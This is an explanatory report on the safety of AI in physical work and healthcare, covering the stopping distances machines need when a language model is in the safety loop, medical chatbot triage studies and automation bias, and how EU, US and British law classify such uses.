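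A scanner has to detect a person far enough away for the machine to stop before they reach it. Pilz's *Effectiveness of safeguards using safety distances* gives the traditional formula from the standard ISO 13855:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

*S* is the separation distance and *K* is how fast the person approaches, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking. *T* is the total time the safety device and the machine take to stop the movement. *C* allows for how far someone can reach past the device before it detects them. If the whole system takes 0.5 seconds:

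*S* = 1.6 × 0.5 + *C* = 0.8 m + *C*

If the stop has to wait 2 seconds for a language model to interpret a camera picture:

*S* = 1.6 × (0.5 + 2) + *C* = 4.0 m + *C*

The person can walk another 3.2 metres during the 2 seconds the model is working. The area to keep clear around a single dangerous point, ignoring *C*, grows from about 2 to 50 square metres, which few factories could spare. A robot that drives towards the person at 1 metre per second during that time needs another 2 metres.

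The 2024 edition of the standard keeps *K* × *T* but splits *C* into two more detailed allowances, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. The new edition also adds a term for hazards that move towards the person.

Many robot models are much faster than this. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) lists response times of about 0.1 to 0.33 seconds, which would add 16 to 53 centimetres to the required distance. *DualCoT-VLA* (2026) measured 0.076 seconds for a model that answered directly, which would add 12 centimetres, and 3.18 seconds when it wrote out its reasoning first, which would add about 5 metres. A fast model could therefore meet the distance requirement in many workplaces.

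Even a fast model may be an unsuitable safeguard. Engineers set *T* to the highest of ten measurements. If a model usually answers in 0.1 seconds but takes 3 seconds once in a thousand answers, there is a 99% chance that all ten measurements will miss the slow answer. If the model doesn't recognise a person, no distance is large enough.

Software that checks a robot's plans also makes too many mistakes to replace a protective stop, although the two do different jobs. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a check that rejected about 90% of instructions that were dangerous in the robot's surroundings. If a robot received one such instruction a day, the check would let one through about every ten days. For a protective stop in frequent use, SIL 2 requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running.

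The protective loop, from the sensor to the brakes, should therefore work without the language model. The model can still request a lower speed or an extra stop, which may help if it detects something the scanner can't. But it shouldn't be able to cancel a stop, raise a speed limit or shrink the protected area.

### When AI can switch a safeguard off

Some companies are already using other kinds of AI in safety systems. The chipmaker NVIDIA describes a system for driverless forklifts that load trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors often mistake the walls or cargo for obstacles and stop it. NVIDIA's system uses fixed cameras and an AI program to detect people in the loading area. If no one is there, the system switches off the forklift's own safety functions until someone enters.

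A program with fixed rules, running on a separate part of the chip, makes the final decision instead of the AI. Another program monitors the cameras and restores the forklift's own protection if, for example, a light fails or steam blocks the view. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the design as a safety concept.

These precautions are sensible, and a forklift that stops constantly gives workers a reason to bypass its safety functions. But if the picture is clear and the AI still misses someone crouching behind a pallet, the camera monitor may not detect a problem. The fixed rules would then work as designed and switch off the forklift's protection based on false information. Using AI to add stops is safer, because the original safeguard still works when the AI misses someone.

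### Robots that fall over when the power goes off

Cutting the power makes most fixed robot arms safe, provided the brakes hold. A walking robot has to adjust its balance constantly, so if it loses power it may fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. It needs a controlled way to crouch or sit down, which makes its balance system part of the protection.

Existing standards leave gaps for mobile robots that actively balance. BSI, the British standards body, says the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, while ISO 10218, for industrial robots, doesn't deal with the risks of moving around. ISO is preparing a standard for balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, ISO 25785-1, which was still a committee draft in mid-2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for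 humanoid robotics are being built*, so the standard may not appear until 2028.

In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoid robots to start working outside safety cages within 18 months.

China also has a draft plan to produce at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety.

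### What stopping the machine can't prevent

A part that slips from a gripper 2 metres up hits the floor in about 0.64 seconds, whether or not the robot stops. Stopping can itself cause a fall if the gripper needs power to hold its load. The separation distances in ISO 13855 don't account for falling or ejected objects (ISO, 2024). The new robot standard requires that a normal stop not release the load by accident, but a robot can still drop a heavy part if the model directs it to grip the part badly. People have to stay out from under the load, and the gripper should keep holding it when the power fails.

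A safety controller also has no information about what the robot is handling. A robot limited to 250 millimetres per second can still pour bleach into acid or leave a knife in a toy box, because neither task requires fast movement or much force. Alt suggests a monitor that checks each pour or placement against the laboratory's records. For the few combinations that could kill someone, keeping one of the bottles out of the robot's reach is simpler.

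An excavator that stops for every passer-by can still cut the side of a trench too steeply. The side may collapse an hour later, when the machine is standing still and a worker has climbed in.

A wrongly assembled product can take even longer to injure someone. A robot may move slowly and gently, with nobody nearby, and still put the wrong brake part in a trolley. If an assembly worker fits that part, the brakes may fail months later on a public road. A scanner that compares each part number with the order could catch the mistake at the trolley.

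## Medical triage and clinical advice

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage rates a case as less urgent than it is, which can delay life-saving treatment. For example, a patient who follows a medical chatbot's advice to wait can die at home. Rating a case as more urgent than it is, called over-triage, mostly wastes time and money.

Besides testing models alone, medical researchers have randomly assigned people to use a language model or do without one, and have deliberately given doctors wrong advice to see whether they would follow it. The physical industries lack this kind of evidence. Most tests in construction, process plants and robotics measured a model working alone.

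OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 10,000 of them has an emergency and ChatGPT tells 5% of that group to wait. That would be 1,150 people a week.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, started testing it two days later and published the results in Nature Medicine in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026). The test used 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs.

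The researchers ran each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether someone else had commented on the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors had already used clinical guidelines to set the correct level. For half of the cases they accepted only one level, and the table shows the results for those cases.

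| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health therefore under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. The 35% and 48% in the paper's abstract are the shares of correct answers, although they appear next to the word "failures".

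The 52% comes from only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic, in 5 of 32 responses, and a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32. The asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without full relief. In one response, ChatGPT Health identified the slightly raised carbon dioxide in the patient's blood as an early sign of poor breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

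Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. The danger seems to lie in worsening illnesses where the patient doesn't yet look very ill.

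### What the odds ratio of 11.7 means

In half of the conditions, the patient passed on a misleading comment, such as a friend's opinion that the problem was nothing serious, or a false alarm. In borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two levels, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with a comment and 3.3% without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

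The percentages differ by a factor of four, so the advice was four times as likely to shift, not 12 times. Calculating directly from the totals gives an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between the cases.

Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the doctors accepted. In cases with a single correct answer of "urgent" or "emergency", comments had no significant effect on under-triage. A friend's opinion can therefore influence the model when a case is borderline, but this doesn't explain the missed asthma attacks.

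Irrelevant test results had a more worrying effect. When one patient described suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses, but it appeared in none after normal blood tests were added to the same message. Blood tests can't show that someone is safe from suicide, so they should not have affected the banner.

### OpenAI's objections and a retest

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time.

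The journal's reviewers had raised similar points. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer says that people in a real emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than ask a chatbot. Another writes that the 960 responses are a weaker stress test than they seem, since most of the variations hardly changed the answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their messages were complete and well organised, so real patients would probably get worse advice.

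Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested part of this dispute in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They gave the same 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original prompt required a single-letter answer, even if the model would normally ask a question. They also used versions that sounded more like a patient and versions that let the model answer freely.

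| Wording and form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged | All 60 cases within the accepted range |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original wording, free answer | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 50.0% | 78.7% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 20.8% | 84.4% |

The scoring explains much of why the free answers look the most dangerous. Typical advice for the diabetic patient was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or there was no way to take them. Two of the six tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the free answers, and they often scored this advice as "within 24–48 hours" because they judged only the main recommendation. They scored no free answer to an emergency as less urgent than that. A doctor reviewed a sample of 23 free answers and rated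 20 as safe.

In a separate experiment with a different description of asthma, three of five models did far worse when they had to choose a letter than when they answered in their own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0 of 25 right with a letter and 25 of 25 in its own words. The answer format can therefore raise or lower the error rate.

The retest weakens the claim that chatbots miss half of all emergencies, but it doesn't show that they triage safely. When the models were given the patient's own wording and could answer freely, none of the six made the emergency department its main recommendation for the asthma patient who described only symptoms. The doctor who reviewed that case for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed with the original standard, so some of the "errors" are disagreements between doctors. "Get seen today" may be reasonable advice at ten in the morning, but late on a Friday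 the patient has to understand that only the emergency department is still open.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, because OpenAI didn't offer it in Australia, where they work. The product has also changed. It ran on a version of GPT-5 mini in January, and OpenAI opened it to American adults in July, according to an update to its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant, which it released in May, is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, and that doctors rated its answers above those written by other doctors. OpenAI doesn't give an under-triage rate for emergencies. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a retest of ChatGPT Health on the original cases.

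### Results for other recent chatbots

Other tests of recent models have found lower rates of under-triage, though none close to zero. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. The under-triage rate across 50 high-risk responses from each was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

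*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) tested chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 112 psychiatric cases. The chatbots under-triaged the case in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%). Of their 786 wrong answers overall, 763 were too urgent. Their stated confidence was high for all 23 missed emergencies, so a patient couldn't have used it to spot them.

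Existing services also make mistakes. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, Britain's telephone and web service for urgent medical problems. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies. The NHS checker recommended a call with a nurse for one of them, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness. Five cases are too few to show which is safer, but a fair assessment of chatbots has to compare them with the services people would otherwise use.

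### When members of the public use the models

All of these tests gave the model a complete description of the case. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when a person has to describe the case to the model. Between August and October 2024, they randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to four groups. Three groups each used one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth could use anything they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the NHS website.

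Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
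| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

The participants with a language model chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group that used its own sources instead. They were worse at naming a relevant condition, with the other group having 1.76 times higher odds of naming one.

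The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations (see the middle rows of the table). Participants often left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, because patients may not know which ones matter.

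The second loss came after the model answered. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant, and participants were poor at picking the right ones. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other, using a different model, got advice to lie down in a dark room.

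Exam questions and simulated patients would not have revealed how often people fail when they use a model for medical advice. On some topics, a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, 60.7% of the simulated patients named a relevant condition. A language model given a written case probably passes on the details more completely than a worried person does.

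In Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI said that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since dealt with some of the concerns. The objection is fair, since all three models are from 2024. In the retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of the newer models' free answers asked the patient a direct question. More questions should reduce the first loss, but they may not help people choose between the right condition and a harmless one. Only another trial with real people could show how much has improved.

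The participants were also healthy people pretending to be ill. Someone in real pain might describe it better, or might be too frightened to read a long answer properly.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, according to NEJM Clinician. They diagnosed six invented patients and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's suggestions. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

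The newsletter AI-Rx, by Patel, reports that doctors given correct advice scored 84.9% and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. It calls this a gap of 14 percentage points, perhaps because the researchers adjusted for other differences, but the difference between the two scores is 11.6. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. The gap appeared even though the doctors had been trained and were free to reject the advice, and only about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT.

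The trial compares wrong advice with right advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no AI at all. Some of the gap may simply be help that the second group didn't get. Suppose right advice raises a doctor's score by 5 points compared with no advice. A gap of 23 points then means that wrong advice lowers it by 18. If *e* is the share of cases in which the model is wrong, the model helps on average only when

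5 × (1 − *e*) > 18 × *e*

which means that *e* must be below 5 ÷ 23, or about 22%. The 5 points are invented, and the calculation treats a missed heart attack like a missed cold. But it shows why a model that is usually right can improve the average even though its errors mislead people.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from AI when it is right. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, although the AI alone did better than the radiologists in either case.

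Warnings seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, gave 72 AI-trained doctors suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each suggestion, based on accuracy ratings from three language models of different families. These doctors scored significantly higher than the others.

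The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other models may spot these more easily than the mistakes a model makes naturally. If all three raters share the original model's misunderstanding, the light will be green and the doctor may check even less.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its earlier software gave reminders based on fixed decision trees, which couldn't handle the variety of problems patients brought in. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on the software that replaced it, AI Consult, which uses an OpenAI model to look for mistakes in a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal and interrupts the clinician only for the most serious concerns.

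OpenAI and Penda compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult and others did not. Independent doctors reviewed the records of a sample of visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. For example, if clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in 100 of 1,000 visits, those with it would make them in 84.

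This study is better evidence of benefit than any from construction or process plants, because it involved real patients and clinicians under real time pressure. However, OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, and the reviewers judged written records. The study found fewer errors in those records but no statistically significant difference in patients' reported recovery.

Penda's clinicians made their own decisions before the tool commented on them, while the doctors in the Pakistani trial could read the AI's suggestion before reaching a diagnosis. This difference may matter. Penda also had to adjust the tool to the clinics' routine and persuade clinicians to use it, so another clinic that bought the same model without doing this might not get the same result.

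*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviewed studies of triage tools, at least one of which is older than modern language models. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%. No study reported serious harm caused by a tool, which is somewhat reassuring. But in one study, 53% of the patients whom the tool rated as emergencies didn't visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some of these patients may have needed emergency care, while the tool may have overestimated the urgency for others.

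### Which products count as medical devices

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, but Congress exempted several kinds of software in 2016.

| Product | Usual position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Program that looks for tumours in an X-ray | Medical device |
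| Tool that suggests diagnoses to a doctor and shows its reasons | Can be exempt |
| App that encourages exercise | Usually exempt, as a wellness product |
| General chatbot that answers a patient's questions | Depends largely on what the maker says it is for |

OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Yet the product tells people how soon to see a doctor, and Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that such products work as triage tools despite the disclaimer. They suggest that consumer health AI may need safety tests before release, as medical devices do. According to Gizmodo, Marty Makary said in early 2026, as FDA commissioner, that some software can provide health information without FDA regulation. Some AI tools can do much more than provide information. Gizmodo also reports that they can now renew prescriptions in Utah.

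The exemption for doctors' tools requires that doctors be able to independently review the reasons for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. But the trial in Pakistan suggests that many doctors will rely on it even when they are free to check.

European Union rules also depend on the maker's stated purpose. Software meant to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from an independent body, and the requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A general chatbot with no stated medical purpose can fall outside these rules even if millions of people use it for medical advice, though general AI law may still apply.

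Medical devices can be approved without a clinical trial. Most AI devices in the United States reach the market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, often using stored records rather than new patients. To improve studies, researchers have agreed on reporting guidelines, including DECIDE-AI for early tests in clinics and CONSORT-AI for randomised trials. These cover details such as how people used the system and what errors it made, but they don't set a safe error rate.

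### Reporting harm after release

Makers of medical devices in the United States must tell the FDA, normally within 30 days, when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily. Britain's Yellow Card scheme also takes reports from the public about medical devices, including software.

A chatbot that isn't a medical device has no such duty. Even where the duty exists, someone has to connect the harm with the advice. If a person with asthma dies after waiting overnight on a chatbot's advice, the death certificate will list asthma, and the family may never open the conversation. Construction has the same gap, because its records would show only a fall from a height, but medicine at least has a system that could collect such cases.

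### What carries over to building sites and control rooms

Of the medical findings, the loss of information between a person and a model probably applies best to construction. The foreman who asked about scaffold planks without giving their strength left out the same kind of detail as Bean's participants. An experienced engineer knows which details matter and should omit fewer of them, so the problem is likely to be worst for new supervisors and small firms with no safety specialist.

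Automation bias probably carries over as well. It appeared in doctors with years of education and specific training on AI, and there is no obvious reason why an engineer reviewing a method statement would be immune. The size of the effect could be quite different, because the doctors had only a written case, while a supervisor can look at the trench and a plant operator can compare the advice with a second gauge. But during an alarm flood, the operator may have no time to check.

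The crisis banner stopped appearing when normal blood test results were added, which suggests a similar risk in control rooms. A plant sends hundreds of normal readings along with the one that matters, and the normal ones might make a model less likely to raise an alarm. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a test would be easy to add to a simulator.

The percentages from these medical tests, such as the 52% under-triage rate for two illnesses, don't predict how often a model will approve a weak scaffold. The cautious bias in the psychiatric test may not extend to construction either. A chatbot can nearly always tell a patient to see a doctor, with little downside for its developer. The equivalent advice on a construction site is to stop work, and in the car-safety test in the section on risk assessments, models often rated real hazards as needing no special measures.

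Penda's arrangement is worth copying because it resembles the advice to list the hazards first and then ask the model what is missing. Its success depended on clinicians who could make reasonable decisions without help and on records detailed enough for the model to check. A one-line entry in a site diary would give the model little to check.

Contractors could also adapt the Pakistani trial, which needed only 44 doctors and six invented patients. Supervisors would review work plans accompanied by AI comments, including some that are seriously wrong. As in the simulator trial suggested for plant operators, a group without AI would show whether the tool helps.

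## Which uses the law and expert bodies treat as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, like the rules on medical devices, classifies software largely by what its provider says it is for. The provider is the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and it must meet strict duties before selling a "high-risk" system. This has odd results in construction, where software that assigns workers to tasks can be high-risk but software that checks whether a beam is strong enough usually isn't. Britain and the United States rely mainly on general duties for employers, which apply whatever technology they use.

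### Two routes into the high-risk class

The first route covers AI in regulated products such as lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. The AI must be such a product or a "safety component" of one, and the law on that product must require an independent body to assess the product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that a product still counts if its manufacturer may skip this assessment by following official standards.

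An AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The draft guidelines give the example of a camera system that stops a robot when someone enters its cell. Under the same guidelines, AI that makes a household gas boiler more efficient has no safety purpose, but it would still be a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form. Failure includes wrong or late answers as well as crashes.

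The second route is a list of uses in eight areas, including policing, education, employment and critical infrastructure. Most are listed because they can affect people's rights, and only a few directly concern physical injury. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises one of these few as AI used as a safety component in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Another covers emergency calls and the triage of emergency patients.

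A provider can claim an exemption for a listed use if the AI does only a minor task, such as preparing material for someone else's decision. Systems that profile individuals can't be exempted. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's risk class, because its purpose stays the same. The software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

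Asking a general chatbot about a trench does not make it high-risk. But a contractor that turns it into a tool for a high-risk use can become its provider, with a provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original developer must then share documentation and known weaknesses, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A developer can therefore avoid this duty by adding a sentence to its terms, which leaves the contractor legally responsible for a model it can't inspect.

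### What the provider and the employer must do

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data to train and test it, and document how it works. The system must log events automatically, be accurate enough for its purpose, and allow people to oversee it. An employer using the system must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell affected workers before using it.

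A company can promise human oversight without having enough reviewers to carry it out. In the 2026 preprint *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, Samsami argues that companies should state how much output their reviewers can actually check. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system makes 400 work assignments a day and a proper check takes ten minutes. One supervisor could check 48 of them in eight hours, or 12%. If the supervisor had to check all 400, there would be only 72 seconds for each.

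### When the rules apply

The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed both. The table shows the current dates, including the start date of a separate law on machinery.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons |
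| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the list |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, and the deadline for equivalent rules on machinery |

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the European Parliament's research service updated that month. Without standards, a provider knows that its system must be accurate enough but has no agreed way to show that it is.

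Older systems are also exempt until their design changes significantly. For example, a company that first sells a worker-assignment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

### Machinery has its own rules

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older law on 20 January 2027. It brings stricter requirements for safety, cybersecurity, AI-enabled functions and technical documentation, according to RISE's *Webinar*, an event notice from a Swedish research institute. An independent body will have to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A machine with such behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space. It must also be able to record data about its safety decisions, and that data must be kept for a year. The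 term "self-evolving" clearly fits a system that keeps learning in use, but it is less clear how well it fits a model that stays fixed after training.

Until July 2026, AI safety components in machinery were also due to come under the AI Act's full duties. The amendments removed most of those duties for machinery and required the European Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes this as moving the protection rather than dropping it.

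Trade unions are less confident. Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, worry that the new rules will be weaker than the old ones. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork. They also describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault.

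Lawmakers also had a reasonable case for the change, since a forklift maker would otherwise have had to apply two overlapping laws to the same AI brake. The AI Act's duties for products hadn't started yet, so forklift drivers didn't lose an existing protection, but it became less certain what their protection would include. Between January 2027 and August 2028, the maker of an AI brake will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, but there may be no detailed rules on training data or human oversight.

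### Five functions on one building project

Samsami applies the AI Act to a hypothetical bridge repair for which a contractor buys one AI platform with five agents. Only two of the five are high-risk, so a single label for the whole platform would be wrong. The table applies the same method to five functions on a building project. Samsami's example has no agent that writes risk assessments or stops a crane, so those two rows are based only on the law.

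| Function | Class under the AI Act | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about drawings | Not high-risk | Not on the list and not part of a regulated product |
| Checking structural compliance | Not high-risk | The list doesn't include buildings or structural design |
| Writing a risk assessment | Normally not high-risk | Not on the list |
| Assigning workers | High-risk if based on behaviour or personal traits | On the list, under employment |
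| Stopping a crane when someone is under the load | Probably high-risk | Safety component of a machine |

**Drawings.** The developer of a tool that searches drawings mainly has to make sure that users know they are dealing with AI. But if the tool returns an outdated foundation plan, the building could end up with too few piles. Samsami cites tests in which commercial legal research tools gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries, even though they looked up documents before answering. Those tools are older and dealt with case law, so the rate for drawings could be quite different.

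**Structural compliance.** Samsami points out that the infrastructure entry on the list covers "management and operation" and doesn't mention buildings, bridges or tunnels. The Act's wording supports this reading for design and inspection, but a system that monitors a bridge and closes it to cars when it detects movement might still count, because it helps to manage road traffic. The product route doesn't cover the building itself, since EU law on construction products isn't among the laws that lead to the high-risk class. AI that checks the beams holding up a lift is therefore not high-risk, even though AI that controls the lift's doors can be.

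The EU's AI Act places no high-risk duties on a chatbot that writes risk assessments, although safety documents were the largest group of uses in HSE's survey. A 1989 EU law still requires employers to assess the risks to their workers, so they remain responsible for a bad assessment.

**Assigning workers.** A program that ranks scaffolders by how fast they worked last month and sends the fastest to the highest jobs would be high-risk from December 2027. Because it profiles individuals, the provider couldn't claim an exemption. A program that only matches workers' free days with open shifts may not be high-risk. The law treats assigning workers as a high-risk use largely to protect them from unfair treatment, but it could also protect them from a ranking that rewards rushing at height.

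A camera system that stops a crane to protect people clearly has a safety purpose. It would probably also need an independent assessment, because the Machinery Regulation lists devices that detect people. Since July 2026, however, the detailed AI duties that apply to it have depended on rules the Commission still has to write. A program that only plans lifts to save time could also be a safety component if its failure could cause a load to swing over people.

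Two of Samsami's conclusions need adjusting. First, Samsami considers it unresolved whether a module that detects tiredness in a machine operator falls under the ban on inferring workers' emotions, which carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But the introduction to the AI Act excludes physical states such as fatigue from its definition of emotions, and gives the detection of tired drivers as an example. A module that only detects fatigue to prevent accidents is therefore probably legal.

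Samsami also recommends classifying each function separately. The Commission's draft guidelines partly support this, but they treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. If one agent predicts which crews will fall behind and another uses the prediction to move individual workers, both may be high-risk. A company therefore has to consider what its agents pass to each other as well as what each one does.

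### Dangerous uses outside the class

A scaffold calculator on a foreman's phone isn't classed as high-risk, and neither is a chatbot that writes a lockout procedure. A document search tool at a nuclear plant probably wouldn't be either, unless it was part of a safety component in the electricity supply.

Whether a process plant is on the list doesn't depend on how dangerous it is. The list can cover AI that monitors water pressure in a public supply, but it doesn't include chemical plants, even if a leak could injure a whole town. AI in a chemical plant can still be high-risk through the product route, for example if it shuts down equipment after detecting flammable gas. A chatbot that gives an operator wrong advice during an alarm flood would normally fall outside that route because it isn't part of such a product.

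Building codes, employers' duties and the separate approval systems for aircraft and nuclear plants still apply to uses outside the high-risk class. But unlike with high-risk uses, nobody has to show in advance that the AI itself is accurate enough for the job.

### Britain's general duty

Britain has no equivalent list. Most of the law that HSE enforces comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. This law mostly sets goals, as British nuclear law does, and HSE says it therefore applies to any technology. An employer must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work and reduce the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". A 1949 court decision interpreted this as taking a precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

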